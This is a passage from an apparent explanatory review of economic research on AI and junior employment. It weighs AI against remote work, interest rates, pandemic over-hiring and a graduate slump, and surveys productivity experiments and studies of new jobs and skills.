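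Remote work accounts for at most three points of the gap here, even using the rival paper's own score. Among jobs that nobody can do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, young workers also did worse in the more exposed occupations, which working from home can hardly have caused.

The Stanford researchers then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires. They conclude that the data sets differ. Lambert and Schindler's draws on online profiles, and the Stanford team's on payrolls. The two teams also define a junior differently. Lambert and Schindler use a seniority grade that Revelio Labs infers from job title and work history, while the Stanford team uses age. A 40-year-old starting again in a junior post therefore counts as junior only for Lambert and Schindler, and a 24-year-old with a senior title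 only for the Stanford team.

It is also hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work because few occupations are exposed to only one of them. The Stanford authors list tellers and bookkeeping clerks as exposed to AI but tied to a workplace, and family therapists and lawyers as able to work remotely but not exposed to AI. Any estimate that separates the two causes depends on such occupations, and tellers and therapists differ in many other ways. Lambert and Schindler's statistical checks suggest that the overlap between AI exposure and remote work did not make their estimates much less precise, but a precise estimate can still come from a poor comparison.

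The causes may also work together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Some of what looks like a delayed effect of remote work could therefore be the effect of those firms adopting AI.

### Interest rates

When borrowing costs rise, firms postpone expansion, and the cheapest way to do that is to stop recruiting. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that this explains the payroll figures better than AI does. Both work for Google, which sells AI. They find, using 238 million American job adverts from September 2019 to August 2025, that adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve began its steepest run of rate rises in four decades that March, and ChatGPT was released more than six months after the peak.

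They add that firms could not have replaced juniors with AI so quickly. Almost half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Firms could not build ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and a version with data protections for companies came out that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

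Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would reduce employment most among the youngest workers. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for one year employers hire and dismiss nobody. A year later there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. Every older group is the same size as before, because as many people have aged into it as have aged out. Employment would fall only among the youngest, even though employers had treated all ages alike.

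The example is correct, and it makes the contrast between age groups weaker evidence for AI than it first appears. But a single year's freeze would leave the young group a quarter short for about four years, until the missing cohort passed 25, and the group would then recover. It would not keep shrinking in the meantime. The kept-pace gap in ADP's data was still widening in June 2026, so employers must have been holding back on young recruits in exposed jobs long after 2022.

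Both sides of the argument about interest rates rely on a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner, which estimated how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to monetary policy. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite it because it found larger reactions among workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its estimates and found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When the study was done, "easy to automate" mostly referred to tasks other than writing and programming. Controlling for the estimates narrows the gap only from 17.9 points to 17.8.

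The Stanford researchers acknowledge a weakness in that control. Zens and his co-authors measured reactions to rate changes before 2020, when those changes worked mainly through goods-producing industries. The 2022 rises may have hit software and finance in ways those measurements don't capture. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

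Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that interest rates affect employment overall but find that they poorly explain the disproportionate fall at entry level. Rates have since stabilised and come down, which gives a better test of the explanation, and the gap has kept growing. Tucker estimates from Census records that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, which is probably the fairest summary of what rates can explain.

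### Adverts and unemployment claims before ChatGPT

In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?*, published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, the bank's economists Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026) compared job adverts for occupations more and less exposed to AI, quarter by quarter. They measured exposure with Anthropic's observed exposure score, which gives more weight to AI use that automates tasks. The two groups had begun to separate before 2022, no further break followed ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023.

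Audoly and his colleagues also found that, within the exposed occupations, adverts for junior and senior posts had fallen broadly in parallel. Iscenko and Curto Millet report the same. This seems to contradict Modestino and Cheng's finding that adverts for junior software developers fell relative to senior ones. Software may be unusual. How posts are labelled may matter too, because the data supplier, Lightcast, decides whether a post is junior from its title and description. Modestino and Cheng found employers asking for more experience under unchanged titles, and a firm that advertises for a "junior analyst" with four years' experience may still count as hiring juniors. Lambert and Schindler, who used Lightcast's data but classified posts by the years of experience requested, did find a fall.

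*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series. It uses monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefit. Claims are normally much rarer in exposed work such as computing than in construction. The difference began to shrink sharply in early 2022 and vanished in some quarters after 2023. Claims in exposed groups stopped rising after ChatGPT's release, at about their pre-pandemic levels.

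They then fitted a model in which exposed occupations could respond both to ChatGPT's release and to the Federal Reserve's interest rate. When the model included only the release date, AI exposure appeared to have a large effect. When it also included the interest rate, the effect of the release became statistically insignificant. Most of the rise in rates came within months of the release, so the two effects are hard to separate, but the result shows that a study using ChatGPT's release as its starting date can easily pick up the effect of something else.

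Benefit claims are a poor guide to beginners because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim, and the Stanford finding is about fewer hires. Frank and colleagues therefore also followed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and this began before ChatGPT was released. They were also scarcer in better-paid jobs generally, which looks more like a broad slump than something specific to work that AI can do.

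The decline's early start is well supported, since several teams found it using different data and exposure scores. It shows that something other than chatbots began the decline. The evidence is mixed on whether the same cause kept it going until 2026, because job adverts stabilised after 2023 but the payroll gap did not. Brynjolfsson told Fortune in June 2026, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

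### Over-hiring and the pandemic boom

Technology companies recruited heavily in 2020 and 2021, when people were living and shopping online. Adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply, as would be expected if firms had hired too many people. Frank and colleagues hypothesize that a change in American tax law also contributed, though they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. From the 2022 tax year, Section 174 required firms to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once, which raised the up-front cost of technical staff. SIEPR also names over-hiring as a reason for layoffs that companies attribute to AI, though personnel executives say AI's effects appear more in merged roles and in posts that firms decide not to fill.

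If this were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear outside technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the estimate for young workers was essentially unchanged when they dropped computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they dropped technology firms. These results also count against Section 174 as a main cause.

Over-hiring elsewhere in the economy is harder to dismiss, because the payroll data show a boom. In firms with records since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed as follows, relative to the least exposed fifth.

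| Date | Relative position, in points from the 2018–2019 level |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | about +13 |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | about −17 |

The fall from the peak to the latest figure is about 30 points. The first 13 points undo the pandemic boom, and the other 17 take exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic level. A critic who measures from 2020 or 2021 can fairly say that much of the decline is a return to normal. The Stanford paper measures from November 2022, when that return was already complete, so the boom does not inflate its headline figure. It argues that a simple correction would have ended then, and that the decline instead continued for more than three years.

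A firm that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 still employs most of them if few have quit or lost their jobs. They are now in their late twenties and know the work, so the firm may need fewer beginners for years. Over-hiring could therefore push the number of employed 22- to 25-year-olds well below normal for a while. But it would be strange for that correction to still be speeding up in its fifth year, and over-hiring in 2021 doesn't explain why the decline is worst in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude.

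### A slump for graduates

Education is the only control the Stanford team tried that halves the estimate. Adding the others leaves an estimate of 8 points, which could be due to chance. Among the rival explanations, a worsening job market for all graduates therefore has the most support in the payroll data. Its causes might include remote work, lost schooling during the pandemic, or too many graduates for the available posts. But the education control is crude, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. That leaves few occupations with similar shares of graduates to compare across levels of exposure.

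In a cleaner test, the researchers looked separately at occupations with many graduates and with few. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall and exposure to AI makes only a modest difference, which fits a general graduate slump. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment has grown overall but fallen in the most exposed occupations, and the gap between more and less exposed occupations appears among workers up to age 30. AI would explain this second pattern, but neither a graduate slump nor remote work does.

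Frank and colleagues found evidence against the idea that AI has hurt graduates' job prospects by devaluing what colleges teach. They matched LinkedIn profiles to 3 million course syllabuses and estimated how far each graduate's courses covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more such coursework found first jobs slightly faster and earned slightly more. This evidence is limited because the latest syllabuses date from 2017 and students choose their own courses. Another finding from the same data fits the AI explanation well. First jobs in occupations more exposed to AI paid noticeably better before the release, but about 70% of that premium was gone afterwards.

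EPI reports that unemployment has risen over three years for both young graduates and young non-graduates. It takes this as a sign that AI is not the driver, since few non-graduates work in occupations exposed to AI. By the same reasoning, remote work would not be the driver either. AI and remote work might still matter for graduates while a weak labour market hurts everyone.

Fairlie and Wu looked for AI's effect among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, where they thought it was most likely to appear. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year because new graduates are looking for work. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared that summer with the previous four summers, and found no spike. When they related unemployment in 2026 to occupations' AI exposure and to the availability of remote work, they found some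 evidence of a link with remote work.

This is the most recent evidence against a large effect of AI, and it comes from a public survey. However, its outcome measure does not distinguish between types of job, so a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. Ozimek and Goldschlag (2026), in *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, also caution that the official unemployment rate excludes people who have given up looking for work, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase on their wider measure either.

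### Why payroll records and the national survey disagree

All of this depends on there being a large national gap to explain. The gap for 2022 to 2024 is 13.2 points in ADP's data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey. The survey's margin of error runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points, so sampling error alone cannot account for the difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference between the survey and ADP's data. Limiting the survey to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP's sample more closely, leaves its gap at 1.9 points, so the kind of worker covered is not the reason. The survey's weights explain a little more. They scale up each response to represent a share of the population, and they changed for 2024 because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration. Such a change can look like a change in employment. Counting respondents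 in each year without weights gives a gap of 4.7 points, which still leaves 8.5 points of the difference unexplained.

Most of the remaining gap between the survey and ADP seems to come from the kinds of employer each covers. In education, health and public administration, the survey shows young people's employment growing 24.5 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, while ADP shows it growing 7.4 points less. Counting respondents without weights lowers the survey's figure for these sectors by 13 points. ADP's sample overrepresents manufacturers, wholesalers, large firms and people in exposed occupations, and underrepresents employers with fewer than ten staff. Its customers in health and education may differ from the hospitals and school districts that do much of the hiring.

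The payroll records and the survey agree closely in professional services, information and finance, so the rival explanations need to account for a gap of more than 20 points in those industries. They may have much less to explain in the economy as a whole.

### A test that would separate the causes

Nearly all these studies compare occupations, and the occupations that score high on AI exposure are also the ones that allow remote work, employ graduates and recently had a hiring boom, so more data of the same kind will not separate the causes. *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, a paper from November 2026, describes both the size and the cause of the fall as unresolved. A better test would compare employers that recruit for the same occupation, using records of when each one started to use AI and where its teams work, because the causes predict different hiring patterns among these employers.

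| Main cause | What junior hiring in the same occupation should do |
|---|---|
| Remote work | Recover when a firm brings its teams back to one office, whether or not it uses AI |
| Interest rates | Recover as credit gets cheaper, most at firms that depend on borrowing |
| Over-hiring | Fall most at firms that expanded fastest in 2020 and 2021, then level off |
| AI | Fall after a firm adopts AI, even where juniors and seniors sit together |

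The most useful cases are firms that changed only one thing, such as those that adopted AI but never went remote. Lambert and Schindler ask for firm-level data on AI use that varies independently of remote work. The Stanford team cannot supply this from its ADP data because ADP removes firms' identities, so the team cannot add outside information on which firms use AI. The team's ideal data set would cover every American job at frequent intervals, with workers' ages and occupations.

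Even that would leave a problem, because firms choose when to adopt AI. A company that already plans to shrink may buy AI to manage with fewer people, and its junior hiring would then fall after adoption even though AI wasn't the cause. Researchers would need some firms to get AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, for instance because a software supplier switched on AI features for its customers in stages.

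## The case that AI opens skilled work to more people

Some economists expect AI to help beginners and people without much formal education, even if junior hiring is weak at the moment. They argue that AI improves the work of the least experienced and least skilled most, so it could let them do jobs that now go to people with more training. They also point to the jobs that AI creates. Support for the first claim comes from experiments in which researchers or employers decided who got an AI tool and then measured the work. These experiments show the tool's effect much more clearly than comparisons between occupations can, but only for the work they covered.

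### The first experiments

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. The company gave agents an AI tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The tool, which ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, followed each chat and suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced resolved about 30% more, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with a slight drop in quality. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

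The researchers suggest that the tool spread the habits of the best agents to everyone else. Weaker agents began to write more like strong ones. When the software broke down, agents still worked faster than they had before the company introduced it, especially those who had followed its advice closely. They had probably learned from it. Newer agents also became less likely to quit.

In a second much-cited experiment, published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, and chose at random who could use ChatGPT. Imas's running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports that those who could use it were 0.8 standard deviations faster, and that graders who did not know who had used it scored their work 0.4 standard deviations higher. The weaker writers gained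 the most.

An experiment the same year with 758 Boston Consulting Group staff found a similar pattern on tasks that GPT-4 could do well. The quality of work rose by about 43% among consultants who had started in the bottom half and by 17% among those in the top half. But on a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they trusted wrong answers that sounded confident.

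### What later experiments found

The early studies compared people whom employers had already hired for the same job. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 with very different schooling. One group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the other had completed more than half of one. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what was going wrong in a business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

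Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group. Both groups improved with AI, and the gap shrank to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. In the chat logs, the better-educated group wrote more detailed requests and organised the work better, which helps to explain why a gap remained.

Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI. Less-educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better (by 0.171 standard deviations) than those who had not, but the gap between the education groups widened again. Those who had relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard at the task.

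In a smaller experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software engineers were asked to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those who used AI scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the others. AI can evidently help beginners produce better work without building their skills.

Much of what experienced staff offer is knowledge of their trade or firm, which the Argentinian task did not require. An experiment at IG, a large British company, tested more directly whether outsiders can do skilled work. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked three groups of staff to plan and then write an article for the company's website. According to Fortune (2026), the groups were web analysts who wrote such articles regularly, marketing specialists who rarely did, and data scientists and software developers whose work had nothing to do with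 writing them. With AI, the marketers caught up with the analysts, but the data scientists and developers did not. Interviews afterwards suggested that this was because the marketers already knew what makes a reader respond, while the technical staff edited the AI's drafts as if they were technical manuals, aiming for brevity and directness. Vendraminelli and colleagues found that AI closed gaps in planning more readily than gaps in writing.

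*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) tested early-career learners who were teaching themselves a technical subject. Skill in questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. This is good news for outsiders if they can learn the skill easily, but those who don't learn it may fall behind.

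Some studies have found the opposite of the early pattern, with the strongest or most experienced gaining most. Several of them are in Imas's review or in the one that Cruces and colleagues give:

- Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp, in a five-month experiment with 640 owners. Average revenue and profit did not change, but firms that had been doing well improved by about 15% and struggling firms did 8–10% worse.
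- Google found that its AI coding tools cut the time developers spent on a task by 21%, and that experienced developers gained more.
- Among more than 160,000 software developers, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found gains concentrated among the experienced, with little sign of benefit to those early in their careers.

AI does not always help experts. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. It began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but so many developers refused to work without AI that METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate how much AI helps. The earlier slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current tools.

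*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2024 experiment with 5,940 first-year support agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The weakest agents gained most in customer ratings. The top fifth received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These agents handled several chats at once, and when they used the AI, they left each customer waiting longer while they attended to others. Across all agents, AI raised ratings slightly but did not change how many customers returned, so some of the weaker agents' improvement was in how the service felt rather than in whether it fixed the problem.

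These results may differ because beginners gain most when they can use a suggestion almost as it stands, as in routine support chats. When users have to judge which advice to follow, as a Kenyan shopkeeper does, people who already know the business gain more. Most of the work that beginners want to move into requires that kind of judgment.

### Expert work without the full training

David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of the broader argument in 2024. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) quotes his view that AI could let more workers take on "higher-stakes decision-making tasks currently arrogated to elite experts", such as doctors and lawyers. The paper's own examples are a nurse practitioner who makes part of a diagnosis with real-time guidance from AI, and a paralegal who prepares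 part of a document that used to need an attorney. Experts are paid more partly because few people can do their work. If more people could, services might become cheaper and good jobs easier to enter.

Autor's condition is that these workers have complementary knowledge. A nurse, unlike someone with no medical training, can notice when a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit the patient. The IG experiment is consistent with this, since AI helped people from a neighbouring occupation more than people from a distant one.

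Because of this condition, Autor's argument is stronger for experienced workers without degrees than for the young graduates whose hiring has fallen. Someone who has worked on a hospital ward for ten years without a medical degree has a lot of tacit knowledge but lacks some codified knowledge, which AI can supply. A new graduate has codified knowledge but lacks much of the tacit kind.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, tried to estimate how large the effect could be. They built a model of the American labour market using a survey that has followed the same people since 1979. In the model, AI can make everyone faster at a task, do the task without a worker, or lower the skill the task requires, which they call simplification. They used language models to rate how far AI could do each of these for every task under slow, moderate and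 rapid progress.

Simplification has the largest effect on inequality, because it lets people with fewer skills compete for jobs that were closed to them. The table gives the results for moderate progress. The 90–10 ratio is the wage that a tenth of workers exceed divided by the wage that nine tenths exceed. In the first column, a ratio of 5 would fall to 3.8.

| | If everyone uses AI | If adopting AI is costly, most of all for less skilled workers |
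|---|---|---|
| 90–10 wage ratio | −24% | −15% |
| Average wage | +28% | +0.3% |

The second column is closer to the present, because Althoff and Reichardt estimated the costs from data on who uses AI now. Inequality still falls, but nearly all the gain in average pay disappears. The model's results are also unwelcome for people hoping to start an office career, because administrative occupations such as financial clerk shrink sharply, while construction and manufacturing become more important. Relative pay often falls most in the occupations that take on the most people, since a job that more people can do pays less. Workers in the model learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their skills, so easier tasks also leave them less skilled on average.

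Workers in the model choose an occupation, and wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one, so the model leaves out beginners who can't find a first job. The estimates therefore describe who could do skilled work in the long run, but can't show whether employers will hire beginners in the meantime. They also depend on language models' judgements of what AI can simplify. Hosseini and Lichtinger modelled entry barriers in a similar way and agree that lower barriers narrow pay differences between occupations. But in their model AI also raises productivity most in highly expert work, and on balance inequality rises.

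### LinkedIn's count of new jobs

The most quoted figures on job creation come from LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (January 2026). LinkedIn estimates that employers worldwide created at least 1.3 million AI-related jobs between 2023 and 2025, and that data centres added more than 600,000 in the latest year. It concludes, "In the near term, AI is creating more jobs than it is replacing," but gives no figure for the jobs replaced.

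The 1.3 million covers five kinds of job: data annotators, AI forensic analysts, heads of AI, AI engineers, and forward-deployed engineers and product managers, who fit AI systems into customers' firms. Data annotators, who label data for AI models, account for 774,000 of these jobs (about 59%), leaving a little over half a million for the other four kinds. Forward-deployed engineering grew 42-fold from 2023 and AI engineering 13-fold, but such multiples are easy to reach from a small base.

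LinkedIn doesn't explain how it reached its figure of 1.3 million. Its text refers to "job opportunities", which suggests adverts, while its chart refers to jobs created, which suggests people in work. In *Struggling to remain relevant during the AI watercooler chat?* (Ahmed, 2026), its head of public policy, Sue Duke, describes an explosion of these roles "on the platform". An advert may not lead to a hire, and a profile may list a few hours of paid labelling alongside a full-time job, so the figure can't be read as a count of full-time posts. LinkedIn also says that these roles did not exist five years ago, although people were labelling images for machine learning well before 2021.

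The data-centre figure is a net increase over one year and includes off-site jobs. The most common role is data-centre technician, with 12% of hires. Five common roles that LinkedIn says don't usually require a bachelor's degree together make up about 20% of hires. None of the ten leading data-centre roles is among the five AI job types, so the two counts probably overlap little, though an AI engineer at a large cloud company could be in both. In *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, Dan Shapero, gives the two figures side by side. Adding them to get 1.9 million would combine two years of AI jobs with one year of data-centre jobs, and some data-centre jobs would exist without AI because the same buildings run ordinary cloud services.

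LinkedIn benefits when employers and workers believe that AI is creating opportunities they need to prepare for. It sells recruitment software and online courses, and the report recommends both by name next to its findings. LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, sells AI. The counts may still be right, but outsiders can't check them, and even if they are accurate, they are small compared with a global workforce of more than three billion.

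LinkedIn also reports that the entry-level share has fallen by no more than 1.5 percentage points since 2022 in any job function it lists. Lambert and Schindler, who also used online profiles, found a much larger fall. The two analyses probably define junior work differently and start from different years, so LinkedIn's figure offers only weak reassurance.

### Why firms might hire fewer of the people AI helps most

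Payroll and résumé data show firms hiring fewer beginners in work that AI can do, although one would expect employers to want more new support agents if AI makes each one 30% more productive. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond recognized that their experiment could not settle how AI affects the hiring of beginners. They had no data on the firm's hiring or wages, and they wrote that firms might hire more novices or build AI that replaces them.

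Lichtinger explains in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* why experiments miss the second possibility. Everyone in an experiment does the same task, whereas in a law firm first-year associates draft memos and partners look after clients. AI may help associates more than partners at drafting memos and still threaten associates more, because drafting memos is the associates' job. Participants in an experiment also always keep their task, so these experiments cannot record a firm's decision not to open a post.

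In their earlier paper on seniority, Hosseini and Lichtinger turned this into a model. They arrange a firm's tasks from simplest to most complex, with juniors doing everything up to some point and seniors doing the rest. The firm's output and wages stay fixed. AI then changes the amount of junior labour the firm needs through three forces:

- *Displacement*: AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do. This always reduces the need for juniors.
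- *Productivity*: juniors work faster on the tasks they keep, so fewer of them can do the same work.
- *Reallocation*: because AI helps juniors more than seniors, the firm hands some senior tasks to juniors. This increases the need for juniors.

In a hypothetical firm, ten juniors each do 100 tasks a month, or 1,000 in total. AI takes over 300 of those tasks and makes the juniors 25% faster at the rest. It helps seniors less, so the firm gives juniors 100 tasks that seniors used to do.

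| | Tasks for juniors | Tasks each junior can do | Juniors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| After displacement | 700 | 100 | 7 |
| After productivity gains | 700 | 125 | 5.6 |
| After reallocation | 800 | 125 | 6.4 |

Without reallocation, the firm could let 4.4 of its ten junior posts lapse, even though each remaining junior would be more productive. To need all ten again, it would have to produce about 79% more (10 ÷ 5.6 = 1.79), which would take ten years at 6% a year, provided AI took over no other tasks. It could also keep all ten by giving them 550 tasks that seniors used to do. In the case in the last row of the table, output would have to rise by about 56% for the firm to need all ten juniors.

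The example assumes that the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a law firm needs a memo for each case however cheap memos become. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for other cases. In their model, labour on each task that juniors keep changes by a factor of

ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

where δ is the juniors' gain in speed and σ measures how easily the firm can do more of one task in place of another. The term ρ is at most 1 and reflects a shift towards the tasks that AI now does cheaply. In the example σ is 0, ρ is 1 and δ is 0.25, so the factor is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, which takes seven juniors to 5.6. If σ is 1, the gain in speed cancels out, but the firm still needs fewer juniors because of ρ. Only if σ is above 1 can faster juniors lead the firm to use more junior labour on these tasks.

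In the model, the larger gains that beginners get from AI in experiments therefore have two opposite effects on the demand for juniors. If the juniors in the example became 50% faster instead of 25%, only 4.7 of them would be needed for the 700 remaining tasks. But a larger speedup than seniors get would also give the firm more reason to hand juniors senior work. The optimists' case depends on this second effect being large. In the model it disappears if AI speeds up seniors just as much, and it is small if seniors' advantage grows quickly as tasks get harder. At IG, technologists could not match the specialists even with AI, which suggests that such advantages can grow quickly.

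Hosseini and Lichtinger used job adverts to look for both displacement, where AI takes over junior tasks, and reallocation, where senior tasks move to juniors. At firms that had adopted AI, where they also found falling junior employment, the tasks AI can do became less common in junior adverts after 2023, which is consistent with displacement. They found no measurable movement of senior tasks into junior adverts. Adverts may leave out work that juniors pick up after they start, so reallocation could be happening undetected, but for now the evidence for displacement is stronger.

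Two of the model's assumptions may make the outlook for juniors look worse than it is. The first is that output stays fixed. Cheaper work may bring in more customers, though the experiments don't measure how many. The second is that AI takes over only junior tasks. If AI could also do senior tasks, firms would need fewer seniors too, but juniors would still lose more as long as most of the automated tasks had been theirs.

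## The case that new jobs around AI go to people already ahead

Sceptics doubt that many people who can't find a traditional junior post will start in one of the jobs AI creates instead. They expect most of these jobs to go to people who already have a degree, technical training or experience. They base this on who got new kinds of work in the past and on what employers now ask of applicants for AI roles.

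### Who got new work in the past

The longest record of new job titles comes from the US Census Bureau. People describe their jobs to it in their own words, and clerks classify the answers with an index of more than 30,000 titles. When clerks keep meeting a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The index gained "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index up to 2018, discarded titles that only reworded old ones, and called employment in the remaining titles new work.

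"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, many of the new titles were in middle-paid factory and clerical work. After 1980, new work in those occupations became much scarcer, and its replacement depended on workers' education. For college-educated workers, new professional jobs made up for the whole decline. For workers without a college education, most of the replacement was in low-paid personal and health services, with only a modest increase in professional jobs.

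Some technologies create more new job titles than others. Autor and his co-authors compared the text of American patents with job titles, which describe what an occupation offers, and with task descriptions, which describe what its workers do. For example, a patent for strengthening fingernails resembles the job titles of people who do nails, while a patent for an automatic mail-processing machine resembles the tasks of mail handlers. Innovations that extended what an occupation could offer led to new titles, while those that took over workers' tasks reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. By this reasoning, an AI system that mostly does existing office tasks would create little new office work.

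The 60% figure is a rough estimate. The Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that an occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5% of its workers as doing new work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, used the confidential survey answers and found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about a third. The 60% is therefore probably too high as well, although the new count is cautious because it treats doubtful matches to new titles as old work.

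In the survey, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. That is a substantial difference when the average is 18.3%. White people, women and city dwellers were also more likely to hold new titles than otherwise similar workers.

The findings on age fit the sceptics' case less well. Workers under 30 were the most likely to be in new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely, both in 2011–2023 and in 1950. New work has historically been good for young people, particularly educated ones.

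People in new work earned 15.6 log points more than others in 2011–2023, mostly because new job titles are concentrated in better-paid occupations. Among similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium was 1.8 log points. It was 3.8 for titles linked to technology, such as database administrator, and 1.0 for others, such as drama therapist. The premium was 4.7 log points for titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 and 1.6 for those from 1980 to 2000. Titles from the 1970s carried no premium.

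Autor and colleagues explain this pattern by scarcity. At first, few people have the expertise a new job needs, so employers pay extra for it, and the premium shrinks as more people learn it. The newest jobs may also simply be better ones. If the scarcity explanation is right, people who can learn the new work early gain the most, and so far they have more often been graduates.

### The IMF's study of new skills

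*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, counts skills instead of job titles. It uses Lightcast's online job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Brazil, Denmark and South Africa. A skill counts as new if less than 1% of the American adverts that listed it between 2010 and 2024 dated from 2010 or 2011, after adjusting for changes in the number of adverts. About one advert in ten in advanced economies lists at least one new skill, compared with about one in twenty in emerging economies.

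More than half of the new skills are in information technology, and nearly a third of those relate to AI. Many are software products, such as Power BI and Tableau, two programs for presenting data that are listed for data analysts. People can learn such programs without a degree, so a new skill in a job advert is not necessarily a barrier in itself.

In the United States and the United Kingdom, job adverts that asked for a new skill offered 3% to 3.4% more pay than very similar adverts that did not. Those that asked for four or more new skills offered 8.5% more in the United States and 15.1% more in the United Kingdom.

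Jaumotte and colleagues compared American commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, between 2013 and 2023 to see how everyone else fared. Each one-percentage-point rise in the share of job adverts asking for new skills came with a 2.3% rise in average wages and a 1.3% rise in employment. The researchers predicted local demand for new skills from earlier demand in California and the United Kingdom, so that a local boom would not distort the result. Managers, engineers and others in high-skill occupations gained most, but low-skill occupations also gained, probably because better-paid people spend more on services. The effects on the white-collar and blue-collar occupations in between were small and could have been due to chance. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, gives routine office jobs as an example of this squeezed middle in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping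 the Future of Work* (2026).

The results were worse for AI skills alone. Greater local demand for them did not raise overall employment. About 30% of workers are in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks but little to help the worker. Five years after employers in an area began asking for AI skills, employment in these occupations was 6.3% lower for each extra percentage point of demand. Demand had risen by 0.57 points, which gives the study's headline figure of 3.6% lower employment (6.3 × 0.57).

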